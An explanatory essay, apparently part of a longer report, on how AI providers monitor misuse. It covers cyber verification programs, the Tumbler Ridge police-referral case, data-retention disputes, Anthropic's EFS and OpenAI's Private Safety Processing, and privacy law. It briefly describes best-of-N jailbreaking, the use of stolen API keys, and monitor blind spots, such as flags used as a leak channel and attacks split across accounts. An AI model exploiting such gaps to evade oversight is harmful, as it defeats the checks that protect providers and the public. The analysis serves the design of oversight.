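Anthropic and OpenAI both reduce blocks for security workers who prove who they are. Anthropic opened its Cyber Verification Program in April 2026, and OpenAI tightened its existing Trusted Access for Cyber program about two weeks later, according to the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026). The security researcher who writes the newsletter was blocked by Claude one morning and had Anthropic's approval that afternoon.

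The current terms are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and in OpenAI's *Troubleshooting OpenAI Daybreak*. (Daybreak is the new name for OpenAI's program.)

| Program and level | Who can get it | What it opens up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis and checking suspected flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized penetration testing and exploit development |
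| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations, after a review involving the US government | Authorized testing of critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organizations and individuals | Fewer refusals from some models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Fewer refusals from more models, and access to specialized security models |

Before granting Red Team Access, Anthropic asks for some of the evidence that a user's requests lack. A penetration testing firm can show a professional accreditation or public credit for a flaw it recently found. A smaller firm without such proof needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers, public information about its services, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference. A company's own testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. That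 approval is the decisive fact in most cases, though Anthropic relies on the company's word for it.

Anthropic continues to monitor approved users. In an email to one customer, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic limited the approval to the work the customer had described and reserved the right to withdraw it. Ransomware development and mass data theft stayed blocked. Participants must normally let Anthropic keep their data, and by default the program requires that people can review automated flags.

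The response to a flag depends on the product. If a request seems offensive or is too ambiguous, OpenAI may block it, slow it down or send it to a fallback model, even if the user has approval. Users who think OpenAI has blocked defensive work by mistake can contact its support staff. In its email, Anthropic directs approved customers to a form for suspected false positives and says a team will review the specific block.

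A person who fails verification has fewer options. OpenAI's support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a forum post, a security researcher whom Anthropic had approved described passing OpenAI's ID check but still being turned down, with no way to escalate. OpenAI has since acknowledged that a technical error in its verification process led it to remove some individuals' access. It apologized and told them to reapply, but didn't promise to restore their access. It is unclear whether the error affected the researcher.

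Rejected applicants to Anthropic's program can reapply after seven days. An earlier version of the terms, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* from October 2026, lists reasons for refusal unrelated to an applicant's conduct, such as the legal environment in which an organization operates. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Daybreak is not available in every region, so an honest tester may be unable to qualify.

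OpenAI's usage policies, as quoted by ConductAtlas, let banned users appeal if they believe the company has made a mistake. The strength of an appeal depends on the evidence a person can offer, so a security tester with a contract is in a much stronger position than a novelist.

Verification reduces false alarms. If 1,500 of the 2,000 security testers in the earlier example verify themselves and the monitor stops flagging them for authorized work, it flags 600 people instead of 2,100, and precision rises from under 5% to about 17%. But a verified account is more valuable to a thief, which is probably why OpenAI requires individuals to use a physical security key and Anthropic is phasing out long-lived API keys. Under OpenAI's addendum, an approved customer must also pay for third-party claims if someone uses its credentials in violation of the agreement, which gives an employer a strong reason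 to watch its own staff.

These programs don't help most of the other people in the table of occupations. Anthropic's program adjusts only cybersecurity safeguards, so a biologist approved at every level would still face the same biology safeguards as anyone else.

### Tumbler Ridge and reports to the police

A provider can also do too little. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) describes how OpenAI's misuse detection systems flagged a ChatGPT account for possible violent activity in June 2025. According to *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026), employees debated whether to tell the Canadian police, but the company's leadership decided that the conversations did not meet its threshold. OpenAI banned the account and contacted nobody. On February 10, 2026, the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people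 and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. In a letter to Canada's AI minister later that month, OpenAI described its threshold for a police report as "an imminent and credible risk". The company said it had made its criteria more flexible because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. It also said it had brought in mental health and behavioral experts for difficult cases. Under the new rules, it would have reported the account.

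The monitor flagged the account and people reviewed it, so detection was not the main failure here. But the ban did not hold, because the attacker had opened a second account. OpenAI told the minister this in the same letter, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). A stateful monitor could keep such a count, but the count's value as evidence would depend on how many harmless people receive as many refusals.

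The legal position is unsettled. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports allegations that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled advice to alert the police, which the company denies. According to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026), British Columbia's September 2026 lawsuit relies on a duty to warn that no court has ever applied to an AI company. On December 7, OpenAI asked federal courts to dismiss the cases, arguing that it does not have the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person.

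OpenAI referred users to law enforcement more than 200 times between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). Rijo notes that the company did not say how many referrals led to arrests, which countries were involved or how many users it had drawn them from. Without such figures, nobody outside OpenAI can estimate the precision of its reports.

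A report can have serious consequences for the person it names. In a case that OpenAI cited as a success, the company passed information about a Brazilian farmer to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. He was accused of talking with ChatGPT for two months about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. He spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies, which would mean they were trying to judge his intent from half of each conversation.

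Some people object to such reports on principle, and better precision would not answer their objection. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, questions how far private companies should have to "work on behalf of the state".

### Matching the response to the evidence

A simple calculation can help a provider choose a response. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged user is malicious, *B* the harm a response prevents if they are, and *C* the harm it causes if they are innocent. The response does more good than harm on average if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

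*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

The following table sets *B* at 100 and uses invented values for *C*:

| Response | Harm to an innocent user (*C*) | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Closer automated monitoring | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Asking the user for an explanation or proof | 1 | 1% |
| Limiting the most dangerous capabilities | 5 | 5% |
| Suspending the account | 50 | 33% |
| Reporting the user to the police | 500 | 83% |

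With these values, the first monitor's flags, which were right 0.4% of the time, would justify only closer monitoring. After the second review, when flags were right 26% of the time, the provider could question the user and limit what the agent will do. The provider would need a person's judgment, and preferably some outside evidence, before suspending anyone.

The milder responses also have weaknesses. Asking the user a question alerts an attacker, who can lie, so it is most useful when the provider can check the answer, for example against a contract or with the user's employer. A limit can be narrow enough that an innocent user loses only some answers and keeps the account, though it may still use a record of earlier conversations. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports one such limit: OpenAI says ChatGPT will share information more cautiously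 when someone's recent chats contain warning signs of violence.

A wrongful suspension can take away a security team's agent while the team is using it to fight off an intruder. When a whole company works through one account, a flag on one employee can also cut off everyone else. A provider should therefore suspend the smallest unit it can, such as one user or one API key, and have someone available to hear an appeal quickly.

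Waiting for better evidence also has risks. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every network alarm is expensive because so many are false, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" as a middle course. An AI provider can make the wait safer by blocking the agent's riskiest actions while a person reviews the case.

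The values in the table would change with the danger. If a report might prevent a mass shooting, *B* could be 10,000 instead of 100, and the probability needed for a police report would fall from 83% to about 5%. This is the best argument for the looser criteria that OpenAI adopted after Tumbler Ridge. But if a provider followed the formula strictly, 19 in 20 of the people it reported could be harmless, and some of them could be held for weeks, as the farmer in Brazil was. A low threshold is easier to defend if a trained person has read the full conversations and the police receive both sides of them and an honest estimate of how likely the threat is to be real.

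## Storing conversations for misuse detection: the 2026 dispute over data retention

Reviewers can't properly assess a misuse flag without the conversations behind it, so someone has to store them. Many businesses with confidential data insisted on zero data retention (ZDR), under which the AI provider keeps nothing. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering ZDR for its most capable models. After customers objected, Anthropic and OpenAI each developed systems that look for misuse across many requests while keeping the conversations from the provider's staff.

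### Anthropic's 30-day rule

The rule Anthropic introduced on June 9 affected organizations that had zero data retention (ZDR), whether they bought Claude directly or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. It changed nothing for people on consumer plans, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

Anthropic argued that some attacks become visible only across several requests. Its simplest example was best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. It also mentioned state-sponsored espionage and data extortion. Detecting these attacks requires records of very different lengths. If hundreds of near-identical prompts arrive within an hour, a monitor needs only that hour of traffic to notice them. But the criminals who stole a company's API keys from its software vendor used one of them for about three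 weeks, and a month-long record is much easier to justify for a campaign like that.

Business customers had to accept the change before they could use the models. At launch, AWS required anyone using Fable 5 through Bedrock to use a programming command to opt into data sharing. AWS blocks any request from a zero-retention account to a model that requires retention. On June 12, Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users, citing a US export control directive. InfoQ (2026) advised teams that had turned on data sharing for a whole account to restore the old setting. Otherwise, the sharing they had turned on for the two models would have stayed on after both were withdrawn. Access had resumed by September.

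The rule prevented banks, healthcare providers and law firms from adopting the models, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an August 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on private questions, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed those questions.

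Other customers had more practical reasons. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a company that gives another supplier access to its data may have to notify all its customers and amend their contracts. Many companies must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. These customers generally accepted the case for monitoring but wanted their own trained and cleared staff to read whatever it flagged.

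Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not adopt it too.

### OpenAI's alternative and Anthropic's revision

OpenAI did not adopt it. On August 19, OpenAI promised to keep offering ZDR for its frontier models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system it was testing to find patterns across interactions without letting its staff read them.

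Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example (The Next Web, *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*). Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in another asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Each conversation looks like ordinary research, but together they might reveal an attempted attack, although a penetration tester with a contract could ask the same questions.

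The Next Web reported that *The Wall Street Journal* saw the preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers. A day later, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic planned to soften its rule. On September 1, the company announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it had developed with more than 100 customers. EFS lets customers keep the conversations in their own cloud storage. A public beta opened to eligible customers on November 23 (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*).

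OpenAI began rolling out its system on September 22, according to the consultancy Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. OpenAI had also promised a technical white paper that month, but it is unclear whether the company has published one.

Until EFS was ready, Anthropic gave eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. AWS will end this temporary arrangement for Bedrock customers on December 31, 2026. In the meantime, Anthropic presumably can't compare these customers' requests over time, although in August it called retention essential for detecting attacks that span multiple requests. Anthropic may have judged that established companies posed little risk for a few months, or been unwilling to lose their business.

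### How the two systems compare

The table draws on the companies' announcements, Abdullahi's report and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*.

| | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the conversations are | On infrastructure the customer controls, or in a planned option, on OpenAI's | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses this |
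| Who controls the encryption keys | The customer, including when OpenAI stores the data | The customer, if it chooses this |
| What the software reads | Related interactions over time | A rolling window of traffic |
| What a flag contains | The type and severity of the activity for OpenAI, and a full alert for the customer | A "Safety Case" with no prompts or responses |
| Who investigates | The customer | The customer's security team, which reports back to Anthropic |
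| Who can act | OpenAI can enforce its rules, and the customer can appeal | The customer; Anthropic's announcement does not describe its own enforcement |

EFS looks for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs that someone is using stolen credentials. A security team can load the Safety Cases into the software it already uses to collect alerts, then open the relevant transcripts in its own storage. Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, so Anthropic's staff may still review flagged conversations if a customer doesn't choose fully automated review.

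Under both systems, somebody still stores the conversations, and "zero" retention means only that the provider doesn't keep a copy. The industry analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade article, that no system can detect behavior over time unless it retains something. In its article, DeepLearning.AI expected EFS to keep the 30-day requirement but move the data to servers the customer chooses.

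Gogia, speaking before Anthropic announced EFS, also thought the companies disagreed mainly about who should hold the evidence. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate cases itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the evidence and the provider to hold only the alert. With EFS, Anthropic has largely adopted OpenAI's position.

### How software could read what staff cannot

A monitor generally has to decrypt a conversation before it can judge what the user is trying to do. Encryption therefore doesn't hide the text from the monitor, even if it hides the text from the provider's employees. To rely on that distinction between software and employees, a customer needs some assurance about what the software does with the text.

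Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk about OpenAI's work, discusses two technologies that could provide it. Confidential computing uses a processor that sets aside protected memory, which the machine's own administrators cannot read. Remote attestation lets that processor prove to another computer which program it is running. A monitor could combine them as follows:

1. The provider shows its monitoring program to the customer or to an auditor, who records its hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters the program).
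2. A server loads the program into protected memory. The processor calculates the hash and signs it with a key built into the chip.
3. The customer's key server checks the signature and compares the hash with the approved one. If both are correct, it releases the decryption key to the protected memory.
4. The program decrypts the conversations and looks for a pattern across them.
5. Only the result leaves the protected memory, for example "attempted intrusion, high severity".

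Neither company said in its announcement whether its system works like this. Anthropic already offers customer-managed encryption keys for data such as chats and files, but these give a weaker assurance. The customer's cloud provider logs each time Anthropic uses a key, so the customer can see that Anthropic's software decrypted something, but not what the software did with the text.

Attestation proves that the server is running the approved program, but not that the program is accurate or harmless. Providers also have to update their detectors as attackers change their methods, and every update changes the hash. Customers must then either check each update carefully, which delays improvements, or approve it automatically, which means trusting the provider again. Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the problems these systems still have to solve.

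Even a very short result carries some information. With 16 types of activity and 4 levels of severity, for example, a flag could have 64 different values, which amounts to

log₂ 64 = 6 bits.

A six-bit flag is far too small to reproduce a conversation. But a faulty or compromised program could in principle send 6,000 bits in 1,000 flags, enough for roughly a hundred words of text. Someone would therefore have to limit and audit the number of flags as well as their content.

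When DeepLearning.AI's article appeared in August, neither company had published either an independent audit of its design or the criteria its software uses to identify a cyberattack. It is also unclear how either system would link related activity across different customers' accounts. Both companies give coordinated accounts as a reason for monitoring, but if each customer's monitor reads only that customer's data, one attacker with keys stolen from four companies will look like four unrelated users. Comparing activity across different clouds seems even harder, because on Bedrock and for some customers of Google's cloud, the cloud host operates the safeguards and all the data stays within its environment.

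### When the customer receives the alert

An alert that goes only to the customer does little good if the customer is the wrongdoer. The Moscow buyer described earlier used Claude to write briefings that told a director how purchases would get around trade controls. If that organization had used EFS, the alert would have gone to the people who wanted the purchases. Its security team could have told Anthropic that nothing was wrong, and Anthropic would have had trouble contradicting them without the transcripts.

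This is less of a problem for the customers that EFS mainly serves. A design bureau evading sanctions would probably not qualify, whereas a large bank has strong reasons to stop an employee or thief who misuses its account. When API keys were stolen through a software vendor, the company that owned them could have canceled the compromised key as soon as it received an alert. Safeguards that judge each request separately also remain in place. Still, a provider that relies on its customers' honesty needs to check who they are before enrolling them, and should keep some way to respond if a serious pattern continues after several alerts.

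The customer is often better placed than the provider to judge an innocent case. But a company that receives the alerts must supply people to read them, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. Suppose 10,000 employees each have 20 sessions a month. If the monitor wrongly flags 1 innocent session in 10,000, the security team gets about 20 false alarms a month. At the 1.47% rate from one of Brown and colleagues' tests of a monitor that works across accounts, the team would get 2,940. Reviewing those at ten minutes each would take about three full-time employees.

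OpenAI's system has the opposite weakness, because OpenAI can act on a signal that its staff can't check. In the previous section's example, suspending an account required at least a 33% probability of misuse, but only 0.4% of the first monitor's flags were correct. A reviewer could separate many of the innocent cases from the real ones by reading the transcripts, but not by reading only a label such as "attempted intrusion, high severity".

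OpenAI lets customers share relevant information to appeal or to explain legitimate activity. This helps a software company that can produce a contract for a security test, but a law firm may be unable to prove its innocence without disclosing a client's secrets. OpenAI could reduce the problem by accepting evidence other than transcripts, or by letting an independent reviewer with the right clearance examine the transcripts on the customer's premises. Until someone has checked the facts, a signal alone seems enough to justify asking the customer a question or temporarily limiting one capability, but not suspending the whole company.

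### Accounts without these protections

Private Safety Processing does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, and ZDR never did. The June rule did not change Anthropic's consumer plans because the company already kept conversations on those plans. A journalist or independent researcher with a personal subscription therefore has less protection from the provider's staff than an employee of a large bank, even if their questions are just as sensitive.

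Some of this difference exists because a personal account has no security team to receive an alert, and attackers can easily open free accounts, as the Iranian malware developer did. The provider may be the only party able to respond. However, its staff don't need access to conversations that no monitor has flagged in order to do so. A provider could also use the protected memory described above for consumer accounts, and give a reviewer the key only after a flag.

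ZDR agreements also leave gaps in businesses' protection. Anthropic excludes beta products and Claude for Work from ZDR unless it has agreed otherwise with the customer. Files uploaded through its Files API stay on its servers until the customer deletes them. A company could therefore believe that Anthropic keeps none of its data while an agent uploads confidential documents through that API.

EFS also doesn't protect employees from their own company. An employee might ask Claude about a medical condition or use it to draft a complaint about a manager. Anthropic's staff can't read those conversations, but the employer may be able to, and it has far more power over the employee than Anthropic does.

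### Privacy costs of a stored record

A monitor that infers users' goals creates new information about them. A biologist's question about a dangerous microbe reveals an interest in it, but a monitor's note that the biologist "may be developing a weapon" is much more damaging and may be false. Such notes can also be kept longer than ordinary conversations. Under the June rule, Anthropic deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days, but according to DeepLearning.AI's article, the company's general policy allows it to keep flagged content for up to two years.

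Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 innocent accounts each month, and the provider keeps every flagged conversation for two years. If the errors are independent, the share of innocent accounts with a suspicious record on file will reach

1 − 0.999²⁴ ≈ 2.4%,

or about 24,000 in every million. A provider can avoid most of this by deleting a flag once a reviewer has cleared it, and by keeping the evidence next to any conclusion that remains.

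Stored conversations can also leak. A provider's archive is an attractive target because it holds many companies' secrets. Moving the logs into each customer's cloud account removes that target, but then their safety depends on how well each customer protects its account. A thief with an administrator's password might take a month of transcripts along with everything else. Deleting old logs promptly limits the loss, and separate encryption keys help if the thief can't get those too. But the transcripts could also help the company find out what a thief did with a stolen key.

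People may also avoid legitimate work if they know it is being recorded. The ARC Prize Foundation, for example, refused to test Fable 5, which deprived the public of an independent measurement of the model. Customer-controlled storage could solve that problem by keeping the test questions away from Anthropic. It would help less when an employee avoids researching a sensitive subject because an employer might see the question. Clear rules about who may open a transcript, and a log that employees' representatives can inspect, would probably reassure more people than encryption alone.

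Data collected for safety is useful for other purposes, so providers may be tempted to reuse it. Anthropic says it has never trained models on enterprise data without explicit permission. Under EFS, neither models nor classifiers train on the content of customers' conversations, according to Pogorelec. Attestation could let customers check part of that promise, because a program that outputs only a category cannot copy transcripts into a training set. But the list of categories could grow. A company that accepts monitoring for weapons and cyberattacks might later find that the same software looks for copyright infringement or contact with a competitor. A contract can prevent this if it names the categories and requires the customer's consent before the provider adds one.

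Courts can override a provider's deletion policy. According to DeepLearning.AI's article, the court hearing *The New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company in 2025 to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had erased. Later that year the court ended the general duty to preserve new logs, but ordered OpenAI to give the news organizations suing it 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who were not involved in the lawsuit.

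OpenAI said the preservation order did not affect ZDR customers because OpenAI had never had their data. It is less certain whether a court could obtain logs that a customer keeps for Private Safety Processing or EFS. Rule 34 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers documents in a party's "possession, custody, or control". A provider that has neither the storage nor the keys could argue that it has none of these. If the provider's software can decrypt the logs whenever needed, the opposing party might reply that this amounts to control. The opposing party could also demand the logs directly from the customer under Rule 45.

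Moving the record therefore protects a company from being drawn into its AI provider's lawsuits, but it also gives the company a month of detailed transcripts that an opponent can request in the company's own lawsuits. Court access is sometimes desirable. For instance, the families suing OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting may need stored conversations to show what OpenAI knew.

### Privacy law

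The GDPR, the European Union's general privacy law, covers personal data, so it applies to a company's secret designs only if they contain information about people. CX Today's report that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR is therefore too broad. The law also permits storage for security. Article 6 allows processing that is necessary for a legitimate interest, unless the rights of the people concerned outweigh it, and Recital 49 recognizes network and information security as such an interest.

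An organization still has to justify how much data it keeps. Article 5 requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose, a principle called data minimization. In June 2026 Anthropic could argue that it had to store conversations to detect a campaign over several weeks. That argument is weaker now that both companies have systems that can leave the conversations with the customer. A regulator might also ask why a company needs to keep every conversation. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues' defense keeps only an account's most suspicious prompts, an approach that would store far less but could miss some attacks.

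Article 5 also limits an organization to using data for the purposes for which it was collected and compatible ones. An employer that stores agent transcripts to detect intrusions can't simply use them later to rank its staff by productivity. A provider normally handles a business customer's data on that customer's instructions, but under Article 28 it takes on the full duties of a "controller" for any processing whose purpose and means it decides itself. Keeping conversations for its own safety program could make it a controller for that processing.

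Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include cases where the person has given explicit consent, but even then they can ask for human intervention and contest the result. In the SCHUFA case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself count as such a decision if someone else relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to an AI monitor. If a security team dismisses an employee because of a Safety Case without reading the transcripts, the decision may still count as solely automated even if a person signs the letter. A provider that automatically bans an individual subscriber would face a similar question.

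Article 88 lets EU countries set more specific rules for monitoring at work. The European Court of Human Rights also set limits in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), where an employer had recorded an employee's private messages on a work account and then dismissed him. The court found that Romania had failed to protect his privacy, partly because Romanian courts had not established whether he was told about the monitoring in advance. It told national courts to consider how far the monitoring went, whether the employer had good reasons and whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

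American employers generally have more freedom to monitor their own systems, although New York's Civil Rights Law requires employers there to give new employees written notice of electronic monitoring. In Germany, section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives works councils, which represent employees, a say in technology that monitors staff behavior. A German employer with a works council would therefore probably need the council's agreement before using EFS to review employees' conversations with Claude.
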